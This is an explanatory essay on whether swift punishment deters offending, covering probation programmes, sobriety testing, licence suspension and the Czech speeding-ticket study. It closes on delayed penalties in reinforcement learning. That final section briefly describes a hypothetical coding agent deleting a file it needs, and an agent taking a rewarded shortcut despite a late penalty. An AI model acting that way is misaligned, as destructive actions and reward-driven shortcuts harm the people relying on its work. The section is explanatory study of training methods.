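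HOPE made punishment more certain as well as faster. On ordinary probation, people took a scheduled drug test about once a month, and the officer could overlook a failure. Suppose that a drug stays detectable for three days and that, on ordinary probation, officers act on one failed test in ten. Someone who uses the drug once, at a random time, has a 10% chance of failing the monthly test and a 1% chance of a penalty. Under HOPE, with a one-in-five chance of a test each day, the same person has about a 49% chance of failing a test, and a penalty almost always follows a failure.

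In this example HOPE makes the penalty nearly 50 times as likely. Imposing it three months sooner would increase its weight by about 1% for someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, and by 30% for the hyperbolic discounter in the earlier example. Even at the yearly factor of 0.022 that Lee and McCrary inferred for Florida teenagers, the penalty would weigh only about 2.6 times as much. The detection figures are illustrative, but the increase in certainty was probably far larger than any gain from speed.

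The length of the jail stay seems to have mattered little. One judge gave an average of six weeks while his colleagues gave about one, and his probationers didn't seem to break the rules any less often. However, everyone on HOPE also faced the threat of a long prison sentence. In a sample of the judges' opening warning, the judge mentions 5, 10 or 20 years for people who keep breaking the rules.

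The view that delay breaks the link between act and penalty can explain only part of HOPE's success. In the programme's pilot, more than half of the participants never missed an appointment or failed a test in their first year, so they had no prompt punishment of their own to learn from. The warning alone may have deterred them. They may also have learned from other people's penalties, since probationers shared a waiting room and could see officers arrest those who failed a test. Probation officers reported that some people on ordinary probation behaved better after seeing these arrests.

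*HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the people in the randomized trial for 76 months. HOPE participants were still less likely to commit new crimes, but the gap was smaller than after one year, and drug crimes accounted for most of it. The researchers also found that probationers overestimated the risk of punishment for a violation. Officers put the risk lower, and the researchers' own estimate was lower still. Officers believed that their colleagues were using discretion over missed appointments, despite the rule that every violation leads to jail. Some of HOPE's effect may therefore have come from a reputation for certain punishment that was no longer fully accurate.

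### Trials outside Hawaii

By January 2015, agencies in 21 states had set up programmes based on HOPE, according to Hawken and colleagues. The US Justice Department funded a trial to test whether HOPE would work elsewhere. Starting in 2012, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned 1,504 people in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, to HOPE or to ordinary probation. They reported in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018) that HOPE did not reduce arrests, revocations or new convictions overall, and that its median cost over six months was significantly higher than that of ordinary probation.

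Some of the detailed results were more favourable. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes on their evidence, reports that in swab tests of 149 participants after a year, those on HOPE were less likely to test positive for drugs. But HOPE participants had more recorded probation violations, perhaps partly because officers tested them often and had to report every failure. They had fewer arrests in Arkansas and Texas, but those in Arkansas were more likely to have a new conviction. With four counties and several outcomes, a few such differences could arise by chance.

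A randomized trial of a similar programme in Delaware, Decide Your Time, found no benefit either. According to CrimeSolutions, O'Connell, Brent and Visher assigned 400 chronic drug users to the programme or to standard probation. Programme participants took a random drug test every week. The first failed test or missed appointment brought four days in a probation violation centre, Saturday treatment sessions and two tests a week for a month. A further failure added a 6 p.m. curfew, and another brought five more days in the centre. An evaluator checked continuously that officers were following the procedure. After 18 months, the two groups did not differ significantly in drug use, arrests or completion of probation.

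HOPE's defenders blame the way the four-county trial was run. *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation*, a post from New York University's Marron Institute, mainly objects that the trial imposed a rigid formula on counties very different from Hawaii and kept them from adapting it. The counties used only jail as a penalty, averaging more than ten days per violation, while Hawaii had come to give two days for most violations. Probationers had too many rules to follow, and some courts jailed people for not paying probation fees. The evaluation also counted results from the first day, before the courts had shown that they would keep their word.

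The post also claims that swift and certain penalties work about equally well regardless of their severity. If so, longer jail stays could explain why HOPE cost more in the four counties, but not why it failed to reduce arrests. The Hawaii trial also counted results from the first day, in an office new to HOPE, although the programme had already run elsewhere in Honolulu for three years and may have had a reputation. The complaint about rules is harder to dismiss. A court that jails people for every violation, including unpaid fees, will jail many people for reasons that have little to do with crime, and they may come to see the programme as unfair.

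Lattimore and colleagues scored each county on how closely it followed eleven elements of the model, including the time to a hearing and the swiftness of penalties. Every county met a 60% standard on at least nine elements and an 80% standard on at least half, and the researchers judged the implementation good to excellent. They also thank Hawken, Kulick and their team for technical assistance, so the counties had help from people who knew the original programme well. But the overall scores don't show how much faster punishment became, because a county could do well on nine elements and still hold its hearings late, and CrimeSolutions notes that not all of the counties ensured swift hearings.

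Ordinary probation may also have been stricter outside Hawaii, which would have left HOPE less room to improve on it. In Delaware, some people eligible for the trial were on intensive probation, which already required weekly contact with an officer. But ordinary probation also differed among the four counties, and Lattimore and colleagues found consistent results across them.

*Economic Evaluation of the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* cites a more favourable study from Washington State, where people under a policy of swift and certain penalties reoffended less than an earlier group. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the difference.

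### Testing drunk drivers twice a day

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme began in 2005 as a pilot for people rearrested for drunk driving. *Using certainty and celerity of sanction to produce specific deterrence* (2016) describes the procedure. To stay free on bond, participants had to stop drinking and take a breath test at the county jail every morning and night. Anyone who failed or missed a test went to jail immediately, typically for a day or two. *A Natural Experiment to Test the Effect of Sanction Certainty and Celerity* (Midgette, Kilmer and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 30,000 people took part between 2005 and 2017, and that they took and passed more than 99% of the breath tests.

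Simply comparing participants with other drunk drivers could mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. In *Using Certainty and Celerity to Deter Crime*, Midgette instead relied on counties having adopted the programme at different times, so that a driver's chance of taking part depended on where and when the police arrested him. Among 20,243 people arrested for a second or third drunk-driving offence, he estimated that the programme reduced rearrests and revocations by 49% after 12 months, 35% after 24 months and 26% after 36 months.

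The effect faded more slowly than the shrinking percentages suggest. The reductions were 13.7, 13.8 and 11.7 percentage points. Together, the percentages and the percentage-point reductions imply the following rates.

| Time since arrest | Rearrested or revoked without 24/7 | With 24/7 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 28% | 14% |
| 24 months | 39% | 26% |
| 36 months | 45% | 33% |

Almost the whole gap appeared in the first year. In the second year, both groups added about 11 points. If participants had learned a lasting lesson from prompt punishment, the gap should have kept growing. The pattern better fits a threat that restrained people mainly while they were taking the tests, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a lasting effect.

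Part of the reduction could come from the way courts record violations. A failed test in 24/7 typically leads to a night in jail that doesn't go on the participant's criminal record, whereas a violation of ordinary probation can lead to revocation, which Midgette counted as a failure. In an earlier study of South Dakota counties, Kilmer and colleagues counted only arrests, so this can't explain their finding that the programme reduced repeat drunk-driving arrests by 12% and domestic-violence arrests by 9%.

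North Dakota started its own version in 2008, in 14 of its 53 counties, and a 2009 law extended it statewide. Midgette and colleagues compared counties before and after they adopted the programme, and estimated that it reduced arrests for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs by about 9%. They allowed for other influences such as the state's oil boom, which they associated with a 22% increase in these arrests. From 2013, people arrested for driving under the influence also lost their licence for a set period and had to join 24/7 if they wanted to drive again, so the threat of a night in jail wasn't the only change.

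Many North Dakota participants wore a bracelet that tested their sweat for alcohol every 30 minutes. The bracelet can detect drinking between breath tests, but an outside expert has to confirm a positive reading, which could delay the penalty. Participants typically had to comply with breath tests for a week to a month before they could switch to a bracelet, so those who wore one had already shown that they could stay sober. This makes it hard to separate the effects of certainty and speed by comparing the bracelet with breath tests.

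Frequent checks alone don't seem to be enough. Midgette and colleagues describe experiments by Petersilia and Turner with intensive supervision programmes, which combined random drug tests with more frequent contact with officers. The programmes uncovered more rule violations but didn't reduce crime. The success of 24/7 may therefore depend on the penalty for a failed test, but the programme made that penalty both nearly certain and almost immediate.

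### Losing a licence before or after conviction

Laws that suspend drunk drivers' licences allow a closer comparison, because the penalties are similar but some come before conviction and others after. In *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement* (2007), Wagenaar and Mildred Maldonado-Molina examined fatal crashes in 46 US states between 1976 and 2002. They analysed monthly figures for each state, allowing for other major drink-driving measures, and combined the results. Suspension before conviction reduced drivers' involvement in alcohol-related fatal crashes by 5%, saving at least 800 lives a year. Suspension after conviction had no discernible effect. They concluded that the speed of a punishment matters more than its severity.

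But suspension before conviction is also more certain, by an amount that depends on how often courts convict. Suppose courts convict 70 of every 100 arrested drivers and suspend their licences six months after arrest, while suspension at arrest applies to 95. Suspension at arrest then makes an arrested driver 36% more likely to lose their licence. Imposing the penalty six months earlier increases its weight by less than 3% for an offender with a discount factor of 0.95 a year, but by 60% for the hyperbolic discounter. The gain in speed could therefore be larger than the gain in certainty, unlike in HOPE, but only if drivers discount steeply.

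Certainty alone doesn't easily explain why later suspension had no discernible effect. If the reduction in crashes were proportional to the chance of losing a licence, and suspension at arrest cut crashes by 5%, suspension after conviction should have cut them by almost 4% in this example. This suggests that speed matters, but the argument depends on the conviction rate. If only 20 of every 100 arrested drivers lost their licence after a conviction, the expected reduction would be about 1%, which could easily have gone undetected.

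There is also evidence that more certain punishment can reduce drunk driving without heavier penalties. Midgette and colleagues cite Ross's 1973 analysis of Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967. The Act made drivers think punishment was more likely, and drunk driving appeared to fall at first, but the effect faded as people realised that the legal system was applying the law half-heartedly.

Suspending licences at arrest might also work by taking dangerous drivers off the road sooner. If this were the main reason, suspension after conviction should also have prevented some crashes, since it takes the same kind of driver off the road a few months later. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina also found similar effects among drivers with alcohol levels below the legal limit, who would usually have kept their licences if the police had stopped them. This suggests that the law made people more careful about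 drinking and driving in general. But some drivers who crash after drinking a little have earlier arrests for driving after drinking a lot, so suspending their licences could have prevented some of these crashes too.

Immediate suspension can also punish people unjustly. In Scientific American's *Roads Safer When Drunk Drivers Immediately Lose License to Kill*, the Columbia law professor Jeffrey Fagan warns that a driver may lose his licence after an arrest that violated his rights. The driver may also dispute the breath test or the officer's reason for stopping him. Fagan says that, according to theory, swifter punishment should deter only marginally more, a much weaker claim than Wagenaar's.

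### Why speed and certainty rise together

Courts find it hard to make punishment much faster without also making it more certain. Hawken and Kleiman write that "Severity is the enemy of swiftness and certainty", because people resist a heavy penalty more and courts need more procedure to impose it. HOPE's hearings average about seven minutes, so a judge can deal with violations quickly and doesn't have to ignore most of them. The programme grew from 35 probationers to more than 1,400 without additional judges, courtrooms or probation officers. Slow procedures limit how many violations a court can punish, so they can weaken deterrence even if offenders neither forget nor discount a delayed punishment.

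It matters whether speed or certainty makes these programmes effective, because speed has drawbacks. HOPE's hearings come at short notice, and all the court employees in Hawken and Kleiman's survey said the programme gave them more work. If certainty is enough, a court could hold its hearings on one fixed day a month and still punish every violation, but that change would make the programme ineffective if speed is essential.

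The unsuccessful trials in Delaware and the four counties offer some evidence about the effect of speed. If punishment really became faster and more certain there but arrests still didn't fall, speed can't have reduced arrests much in those places unless another part of the programme cancelled its effect. A successful programme doesn't show whether speed helped, because certainty could account for all of its success.

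A court could test the effect of speed directly by giving everyone the same drug tests and the same jail stay for every failure, and randomly deciding whether the stay begins that day or a month later. Midgette and colleagues call for randomized trials that vary the time people spend on 24/7, the testing technology or the level of the penalty, but they don't mention varying the delay. The speeding tickets in Říčany come closer to such a test, because the cameras and the fine stayed the same while the wait for a ticket changed.

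## Studies that separate delay from certainty and severity

Dušek and Traxler compared car owners in Říčany who had all received a first ticket for $40. A second offence didn't raise the fine, and the town didn't report tickets to insurers. If owners who got their tickets late behaved differently from those who got them early, delay is therefore a much more likely cause than it would be in HOPE or 24/7 Sobriety.

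### How the delays arose

The delays in the first year were unplanned and had an administrative cause. Four cameras were working by September 2014, but the national police had to approve each one separately before the town could send tickets from it. The approvals came between mid-October and early December, and within days of each one the office sent out all the accumulated tickets from that camera. Two people who sped in the same week could therefore get their tickets weeks apart if they had passed different cameras.

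In March 2015 a fifth camera started working and produced by far the most tickets. The office fell behind, and the median wait before it sent a ticket rose from 5 days to 90. That summer it hired more staff. Some worked through the oldest cases while others took cases at most 50 days old, so people who had sped in the same week again waited very different lengths of time. The study includes 14,251 tickets from this backlog period.

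From October 2015 to January 2017, Dušek and Traxler varied the delay deliberately. With the town's cooperation, they changed the office's software to list each day's offences in random order. One employee started at the top of the list for a recent day and processed 30 to 40% of the cases, whose tickets went out within about four days. The remaining cases joined the backlog, and their tickets typically went out two to four weeks after the offence. This randomized period provided another 11,232 tickets.

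The randomized period provides the best evidence about very fast tickets, because chance decided who got one. Randomization guards against hidden differences between drivers better than adjusting for the camera and the month of the offence, as Dušek and Traxler had to do for the backlog period. But only 333 tickets in the randomized period went out after more than four weeks, so the evidence about delays of one to three months comes from the backlog.

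The cameras record every passing car, so Dušek and Traxler could compare each car's rides in the 32 weeks before its ticket arrived with its rides in the 24 weeks afterwards. They had about 540,000 rides by 9,069 cars from the backlog period and 308,000 rides by 6,687 cars from the randomized period.

### The same drop in speeding at every delay

Drivers slowed down as soon as the ticket came. Before the ticket, they had exceeded the limit on about a quarter of their rides. This share fell by 44% in the backlog period and 34% in the randomized period, and it stayed lower for all 24 weeks. Average speed fell by about 3%.

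A longer delay made almost no difference to the drop in speeding, but it did affect whether people paid on time.

| Time from offence to sending | Drop in share of rides over the limit | Fines paid on time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 days | 12.1 points | 73.3% |
| 5 days to 4 weeks | 10.8 points | 72.2% |
| 4 to 8 weeks | 10.9 points | 66.9% |
| 8 to 12 weeks | 11.0 points | 65.6% |
| 12 to 16 weeks | 11.3 points | 65.4% |

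The study was large enough to detect a substantial effect of delay on speeding. If tickets sent after 12 to 16 weeks reduced speeding less than tickets sent within four weeks, the difference was at most about two points, given the margins of error.

The results for tickets sent very quickly are less consistent. In the backlog period, tickets sent within four days reduced average speed by about 0.35 km/h more than slower tickets did, but there were only 843 of them. In the randomized period, the 3,337 tickets sent within four days reduced average speed by slightly less than slower tickets did. Because both results are weak and they conflict, Dušek and Traxler conclude that the speed of punishment had no robust effect on driving.

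Dušek and Traxler also had to account for drivers who disappeared from the data. The comparison included only cars that passed a camera at least once before their ticket and at least once afterwards. A driver who used the road for only a month could therefore be included only if the ticket came quickly. About 72% of the cars with tickets sent between five days and four weeks met this condition, compared with 57% of those with tickets sent after 12 to 16 weeks. If regular commuters respond more strongly to tickets, this difference could have hidden a harmful effect of delay. To check, they repeated the analysis with a looser condition that admitted 12,549 cars and almost removed the difference. The results were very similar.

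In a 2015 draft on the same cameras, Dušek and Traxler had reported the opposite. They estimated that a ticket reduced the chance of speeding on a given ride by 18 percentage points if it arrived within two weeks of the offence, by 16 points if it arrived after two to four weeks, and by only 7 points if it arrived after more than eight weeks.

The likely reason is that Dušek and Traxler counted different rides in the two versions. In 2015, they compared the 12 weeks after a ticket's arrival with the four weeks before it. If the ticket arrived within four weeks of the offence, the earlier period included the offence itself, when the driver was speeding by definition. Suppose someone speeds on 20% of his rides and passes the cameras five times in those four weeks, once while committing the offence. His speeding rate for that period would average 36%, so he would seem to improve by 16 percentage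 points even if he ignored the ticket. If the ticket arrived later, the offence fell outside the period and did not inflate the earlier rate. This would explain why the advantage of fast tickets disappeared after exactly four weeks. In the 2024 version, they left out the ride that led to the ticket.

In another version, *Swiftness of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler reported only "limited evidence" that the speed of punishment affected driving. The 2024 version was still a working paper in April 2026, though *The Economic Journal* has conditionally accepted it. The findings had not changed when Dušek lectured on it in Hamburg in June 2026.

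### What the result means for learning and discounting

Drivers seem to have learned just as much from a ticket that came three months late as from a prompt one, whereas Beccaria's argument implies that delay should have weakened the link between speeding and the fine. In an earlier study of the Říčany cameras, people who had received a single ticket were still driving more slowly two years later, even away from where the camera had caught them (Hertie School, *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, 2020).

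The result is weaker evidence against the discounting view, because a driver who has received a late ticket weighs the next fine, not the last one, when deciding whether to speed again. The earlier delay can affect that decision only if it makes him expect the next ticket to be late too.

Dušek and Traxler put this into a formula. Let q be the chance, as the driver sees it, that the next ticket will arrive one period after the offence, with a remaining chance of 1 − q that it will arrive after two periods. The weight he gives to the expected fine is then

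βδ[q(1 − δ) + δ]

Here δ is the discount factor for one period and β is the extra discount from present bias. A driver who is sure the ticket will come after one period gives it a weight of βδ, and one who is sure it will take two periods gives it a weight of βδ². Present bias reduces both weights by the same proportion, because even a fast ticket comes after the drive. Present bias therefore can't explain why a fast ticket would deter more than a slow one.

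If each period is three months, expecting the slower ticket reduces the fine's weight by only about 7%, even at the Italian ex-prisoners' yearly discount factor of 0.74. At the factor of 0.022 that Lee and McCrary inferred for Florida teenagers, the fine would lose more than 60% of its weight, and only someone who discounts about that steeply would care a great deal about the delay. Any such effect would appear in the estimates of later speeding only if a single late ticket had convinced drivers that tickets usually come late. The result is therefore what one would expect from drivers who discount moderately.

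The size of the fine wasn't decisive either, according to the Hertie School. If drivers respond mainly to having been caught, it should make little difference to them if the fine carries slightly less weight, whatever the reason.

### Earlier tickets changed driving earlier

Fast tickets still had a clear benefit, because drivers didn't slow down until the ticket arrived. When Dušek and Traxler counted from the day of the offence instead of the day of delivery, cars with fast tickets slowed down first and the others followed as their tickets came. Dušek and Traxler found no detectable difference between the groups after week 13, when all of them had received their tickets.

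A commuter who passes a camera ten times a week makes 120 passes in 12 weeks. If a ticket lowers his speeding rate by 10.8 percentage points, sending it 12 weeks later means about 13 more passes over the limit. Delay has this effect whenever people keep repeating an offence until they learn they were caught, regardless of which theory of memory or discounting is right.

Dušek and Traxler conclude that, ignoring administrative constraints, the office should send tickets within a day of the offence. Police in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have tested systems that text drivers within minutes, although the message could distract someone who is still driving.

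### Late tickets and unpaid fines

When the office took more than four weeks to send a ticket, the share of owners who paid on time (within 15 days of delivery) fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, or 7 to 9%. The evidence that very fast tickets helped is weaker. In the randomized period, owners whose tickets went out the day after the offence were 4.2 percentage points more likely to pay on time than those whose tickets went out after 5 to 14 days (p = 0.066). For tickets sent on the second day, the difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

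Dušek and Traxler think people treat a late ticket as a sign that the town is bad at collecting fines. An owner who doesn't pay on time may escape payment, or may have to pay a penalty that raises the total to as much as 5,000 crowns (about $220). If he expected the maximum and cared only about the average cost, he would pay the 900 crowns on time as long as he thought the chance of enforcement was above 18%. He doesn't know the real chance, so if the ticket arrives three months late, he might decide the office is disorganized, lower his estimate from 20% to 15%, and not pay.

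A late ticket gives the driver no similar reason to keep speeding. Like an early ticket, it proves that the cameras work and that speeding on that road can cost him money. On this account, drivers responded differently because a ticket is direct evidence about how speed limits are enforced but only indirect evidence about how unpaid fines are enforced.

Another possible reason for the drop in payments is that the town has only a year to collect, so an owner who knows this might think a late ticket gives him a better chance of avoiding the fine. But then the payment rate should keep falling as the delay grows, whereas it dropped once tickets were more than about three weeks late and then stayed roughly level. The time limit also wouldn't explain why tickets sent within a day were paid more often, if that effect is real.

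Dušek and Traxler also mention forgetting and resentment as possible explanations. An owner who can't remember the drive may doubt that the ticket is right, and one who has waited months for a ticket may see no reason to pay quickly. Dušek and Traxler prefer their own explanation, but they didn't ask owners for their views on the town's enforcement, and resentment in particular could produce much the same pattern.

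Most late payers eventually paid. In the backlog period, the differences between early and late tickets were smaller and mostly no longer significant after 100 days, probably because the office had pursued the people who hadn't paid. The delay therefore took up the town's time and created administrative work more than it reduced the fines collected.

If the signalling account is right, delay also affects the perceived certainty of punishment in a way Bentham didn't mention. People may have concluded from the delay that they could escape punishment, whether or not the chance of enforcement had changed.

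### What crime scholars expected

Dušek and Traxler also surveyed researchers who had published on crime in economics, law and economics, or criminology journals between 2005 and 2019. Of the 1,906 people they invited, 203 completed the survey. Among those who answered the opening question, 48% thought swiftness played a major role in deterring someone who had been punished, and another 24% thought it played a minor one. Economists were more likely than criminologists to choose a major role (54% against 38%). Yet 35% said they knew of no evidence on the question, and 22% said the evidence was scarce.

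The scholars then read a description of the cameras and the fine in the survey. They learned that tickets sent after one to two weeks lowered the speeding rate from 30% to 20%, and that owners paid about 75% of those tickets on time. They had to predict the results for faster and slower tickets.

| Ticket sent | Outcome | Average prediction | Estimate from the tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 days | Drop in speeding | 5.6 points larger | 0.4 points larger, not significant |
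| After 4 to 8 weeks | Drop in speeding | 3.4 points smaller | 0.1 points larger, not significant |
| Within 4 days | Payment on time | 0.6 points higher | 1.0 point higher, not significant |
| After 4 to 8 weeks | Payment on time | 12.4 points lower | 5.3 points lower |

The estimates for late tickets use a wider baseline of five days to four weeks. The scholars predicted the effects on payment well. Their average prediction for late tickets was too pessimistic, but their median prediction was a fall of 5 points, almost exactly what happened. They were wrong about how both fast and slow tickets would affect speeding, and the effect they expected from a fast ticket was far outside the margin of error.

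The survey may exaggerate how strongly researchers believe in speed. Only about 11% of those invited completed it, and people who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Asking for separate predictions about fast and slow tickets may also have suggested that their effects differ. Even so, many of the researchers who responded were confident about swift punishment despite knowing of little evidence for it.

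### Limits of the ticket study

A $40 fine is a small penalty and the longest delays were about 100 days, so the study can't show whether a year's wait would make a prison sentence less effective. Company cars made up about 45% of the sample, and an employee may hear about a ticket some time after the firm receives it, so the actual delay for some drivers was longer than recorded.

The notice and the penalty also came close together, so the tickets provide no evidence about a long wait between the two, like the one a defendant on bail faces.

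The study also tests only specific deterrence, because everyone in the comparison had received a ticket. If a town became known for taking three months to send tickets, people who had never had one might worry less about speeding. The comparison would not show this effect, because fast and slow tickets went to drivers on the same roads at the same time, and the town's reputation would have influenced both groups alike.

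### Faster and slower courts

For more serious offences, researchers have mostly had to compare courts before and after a reform, or courts in different places. Andersen's study of young offenders in Denmark used a change that shortened the time from charges to imprisonment. Dušek and Traxler report that he found faster cases led to more reoffending, the opposite of what advocates of swift punishment would predict.

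But a teenager whose case moves faster also enters and leaves prison at a younger age, and younger offenders generally reoffend more. The faster case also changes which months he spends locked up and unable to commit crimes. Dušek and Traxler therefore interpret Andersen's result as the combined effect of ageing, imprisonment and deterrence. Prompt punishment could have deterred some of these young people even if the other effects outweighed that deterrence.

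In an earlier study, *Time to Punishment* (2015), Dušek examined crime rates after a Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure and found only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement. Unlike Andersen's study, this one could capture general deterrence, since crime rates include offences by people whom no court has punished. But a shorter procedure can also save police time that might go to catching more offenders, so even a weak effect could come from greater certainty. On the other hand, would-be burglars who didn't know about the reform had no reason to respond to it, so the study could underestimate the effect of a faster procedure that everyone knew about.

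Evidence from Italy suggests a larger effect. Dalla Pellegrina (2008), in *Court delays and crime deterrence*, found that longer trials led to more property crime. A simple comparison of trial length and crime rates couldn't have established this, because more crime also leads to more trials, which slow the courts. *Courts Delays and Crime Deterrence*, the working-paper version, used data from 1999 to 2002 and addressed this problem by using geographical distance to predict which places belonged to peripheral courts. These courts are typically considered less efficient than the main ones. Crime doesn't change the distance between towns, so the part of the delay that distance predicts can't be a result of crime.

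This method works only if distance affects crime through the courts alone. Remote places may have fewer police or different opportunities for theft, and either could affect property crime directly.

Even if slow trials did cause the extra crime, discounting may not be the reason. *The adverse effect of trial duration on the use of plea bargaining* explains that Italian courts must acquit a defendant whose trial exceeds a time limit, whatever the evidence, so slow courts let more people escape punishment. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a 1,000 penalty was 25%. If a fifth of those cases ran out of time, the chance would fall to 20% and the expected penalty from 250 to 200. For someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a delay of more than four years would cause the same loss. Dalla Pellegrina allows for both explanations without choosing between them.

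In a newer Italian study, Denti and Di Cataldo (2026) examined a reform that merged first-instance courts. They found that the mergers made criminal courts significantly more efficient and helped limit property crime and organized crime, but not violent crime. Comparing changes over time is more convincing than relying on distance, since permanent differences between places can't explain the result. But a more efficient court probably also completes more cases before they expire, so the reform may have deterred crime by making punishment more certain.

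### Comparisons between areas and between offenders

*Classical deterrence theory revisited* (Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) included the certainty, severity and speed of punishment in a single statistical model. The model used several years of crime records from 41 police force areas in England and Wales.

| Aspect of punishment | Theft | Burglary | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
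| Certainty (detection by the police) | Linked | Linked | Not linked |
| Severity (average prison sentence) | Not linked | Linked | Not linked |
| Speed | Linked | Not linked | Not linked |

Putting certainty, severity and speed in one model reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of certainty for that of speed. But causation could still run the other way, because a rise in theft gives the courts more cases and can slow them down. A significant result could also be due to chance. Testing speed against three kinds of crime at the usual 5% level gives about a 14% chance of at least one significant result even if speed has no effect, assuming the tests are independent.

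The split between theft and violence resembles the Italian results and Nagin and Pogarsky's finding that discounting predicted property offences but not violent ones. In England and Wales, detection was also linked to theft and burglary but not to violence. The pattern therefore suggests that thieves respond to incentives more than violent offenders do, but it does not show that they respond to faster courts. Abramovaite and colleagues mention the different motives for these crimes and problems with the data as explanations for their results.

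Records of individual offenders show how soon each person was penalised, unlike averages for whole areas. In *Punishment Celerity and Severity*, Yu (1994) used the files of 13,801 New York drivers with at least one conviction for driving while intoxicated. Larger fines were associated with less repeat drunk driving when the driver also had to lose their licence. Swiftly imposed fines had some effect, but licence penalties had no independent effect.

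Yu suggests this may be because courts impose harsher licence penalties for more serious offences. The drivers with the harshest penalties would then also be the most likely to reoffend, which could hide any benefit of the penalties. A similar problem affects the result for swift fines. Drivers who plead guilty at the first opportunity will probably be fined sooner than those who fight the case, and they may already have decided to stop driving drunk. Random assignment removed this problem for the fast tickets in Říčany, but the New York drivers were not randomly assigned to faster or slower fines.

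The evidence on executions is weaker still. In *Deterrence and the Celerity of the Death Penalty*, Bailey compared homicide rates between US states, using several measures of executions and adjusting for social and demographic differences. He found no evidence that either the speed or the certainty of execution deterred homicide. But high murder rates may lead states to execute murderers more quickly, which could hide a deterrent effect. And because Bailey found no effect of certainty either, his results don't suggest that speed matters less than certainty.

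## Penalties for AI systems that learn from late feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase their total. A penalty is a negative reward. Suppose that at step 40 the coding agent in the earlier example deletes the file it needs, and at step 500 its tests fail and it gets a score of −1. The training algorithm uses that score to make some of the agent's actions less likely next time, which is punishment in the psychologist's sense even if the agent feels nothing.

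Some of the processes that weaken late punishment in animals and people have counterparts in AI systems. A learning algorithm has to solve the credit assignment problem. It may also give later penalties less weight, using a discount factor that its designers chose. An immediate reward can outweigh a late penalty, as it did for Moffitt's car thief. Dread has no counterpart unless the designers add a penalty for each step of waiting. Present bias doesn't normally arise either, because standard algorithms discount exponentially.

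### Delays of observation, action and reward

In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, Liotet (2023) distinguishes three kinds of delay. With an observation delay, the agent sees its surroundings as they were some steps ago, as when a flying robot sends its readings over Wi-Fi. With an action delay, an action takes effect some steps after the agent chooses it. With a reward delay, the reward or penalty for an action arrives late.

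Liotet proves that longer observation and action delays lower the total reward that even a perfectly trained agent can reach. For example, a coding agent with an out-of-date list of files may delete the wrong one no matter how often its trainers have penalized it for this. A reward delay, by contrast, slows learning but has little effect on the agent's final performance, as long as the algorithm matches each reward to the right action.

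In theory, observation and action delays are interchangeable. An agent that sees three steps late and acts two steps late faces the same problem as one that sees five steps late. Both must allow for five actions whose results they haven't seen yet. With four possible actions, there are 1,024 possible sequences for every situation the agent observes. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar equivalence for teams of agents. In their experiments, however, learning was harder with action delays, partly because standard algorithms credited the wrong actions. They avoided this by training a team with observation delays and then using it, without further training, with action delays.

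Liotet also distinguishes late rewards from sparse ones. It's hard to say what each move in a chess game is worth, so a designer may give a single reward for the result. The coding agent's test score is sparse in this sense. Nobody scored the deletion itself, so there was no separate penalty to deliver early or late.

### How a late penalty loses weight

Most algorithms apply the discount factor once for every step of delay.

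| Steps until the penalty | Weight at a factor of 0.99 | At 0.999 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 100% |

Suppose a shortcut brings an immediate reward of 1 and a certain penalty of 10 later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the discounted penalty falls below 1 after 230 steps. If the penalty came later than that, an agent that had learned its exact size and timing would still take the shortcut, so better credit assignment wouldn't change its choice.

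Designers of AI systems can choose how much a system discounts future penalties, whereas legislators have to accept however much offenders discount them. With a discount factor of 1, a delayed penalty counts as much as an immediate one. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting as common practice when training language models on human feedback. Designers still need a factor below 1 for tasks that never end, where the total reward could otherwise be infinite.

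The discount factor also applies per step rather than per hour. At a factor of 0.99, a penalty that comes 100 steps after an action keeps 37% of its weight, whether those steps took a minute or a month.

With a discount factor of 1, the failed test counts in full at each of the 500 steps. The algorithm still has to identify which steps caused the failure.

### Eligibility traces

One older solution is the eligibility trace, a number that records how much of the next reward or penalty each recent action should receive. An action's trace starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. When a penalty arrives, the algorithm adjusts each action in proportion to its remaining trace.

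Suppose the traces shrink by 10% a step and a penalty of −1 arrives ten steps after the deletion. The deletion's trace is then 0.35, while the trace of a harmless action one step before the penalty is 0.9. The harmless action gets more than twice as much blame, much as Moffitt's thief might learn to avoid busy streets rather than to stop stealing cars. This error can correct itself over many attempts, because the harmless action will also occur in attempts that end well. But if the penalty comes 100 steps after the deletion, the deletion's trace is only 0.00003 and it gets almost no blame.

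Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, contains a similar fading weight. It trains two things together, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward still to come. If V(t) is the critic's prediction at step t and r(t) is the reward for that step, then

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the critic had predicted. The credit for the action at step t is

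δ(t) + (γλ)δ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a second factor between 0 and 1, the trace parameter. Even with γ at 1, a common λ of 0.95 leaves a surprise 100 steps later with only 0.6% of its weight.

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a language model to solve competition mathematics problems with long written reasoning, and rewarded it only for the final answer. With standard PPO, the answers became shorter and the results got worse. The researchers then trained the critic in advance and set its λ to 1, while keeping a lower value for the policy. The score on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0. Both changes contributed, so removing the fading weight from the critic's training explains only part of the improvement.

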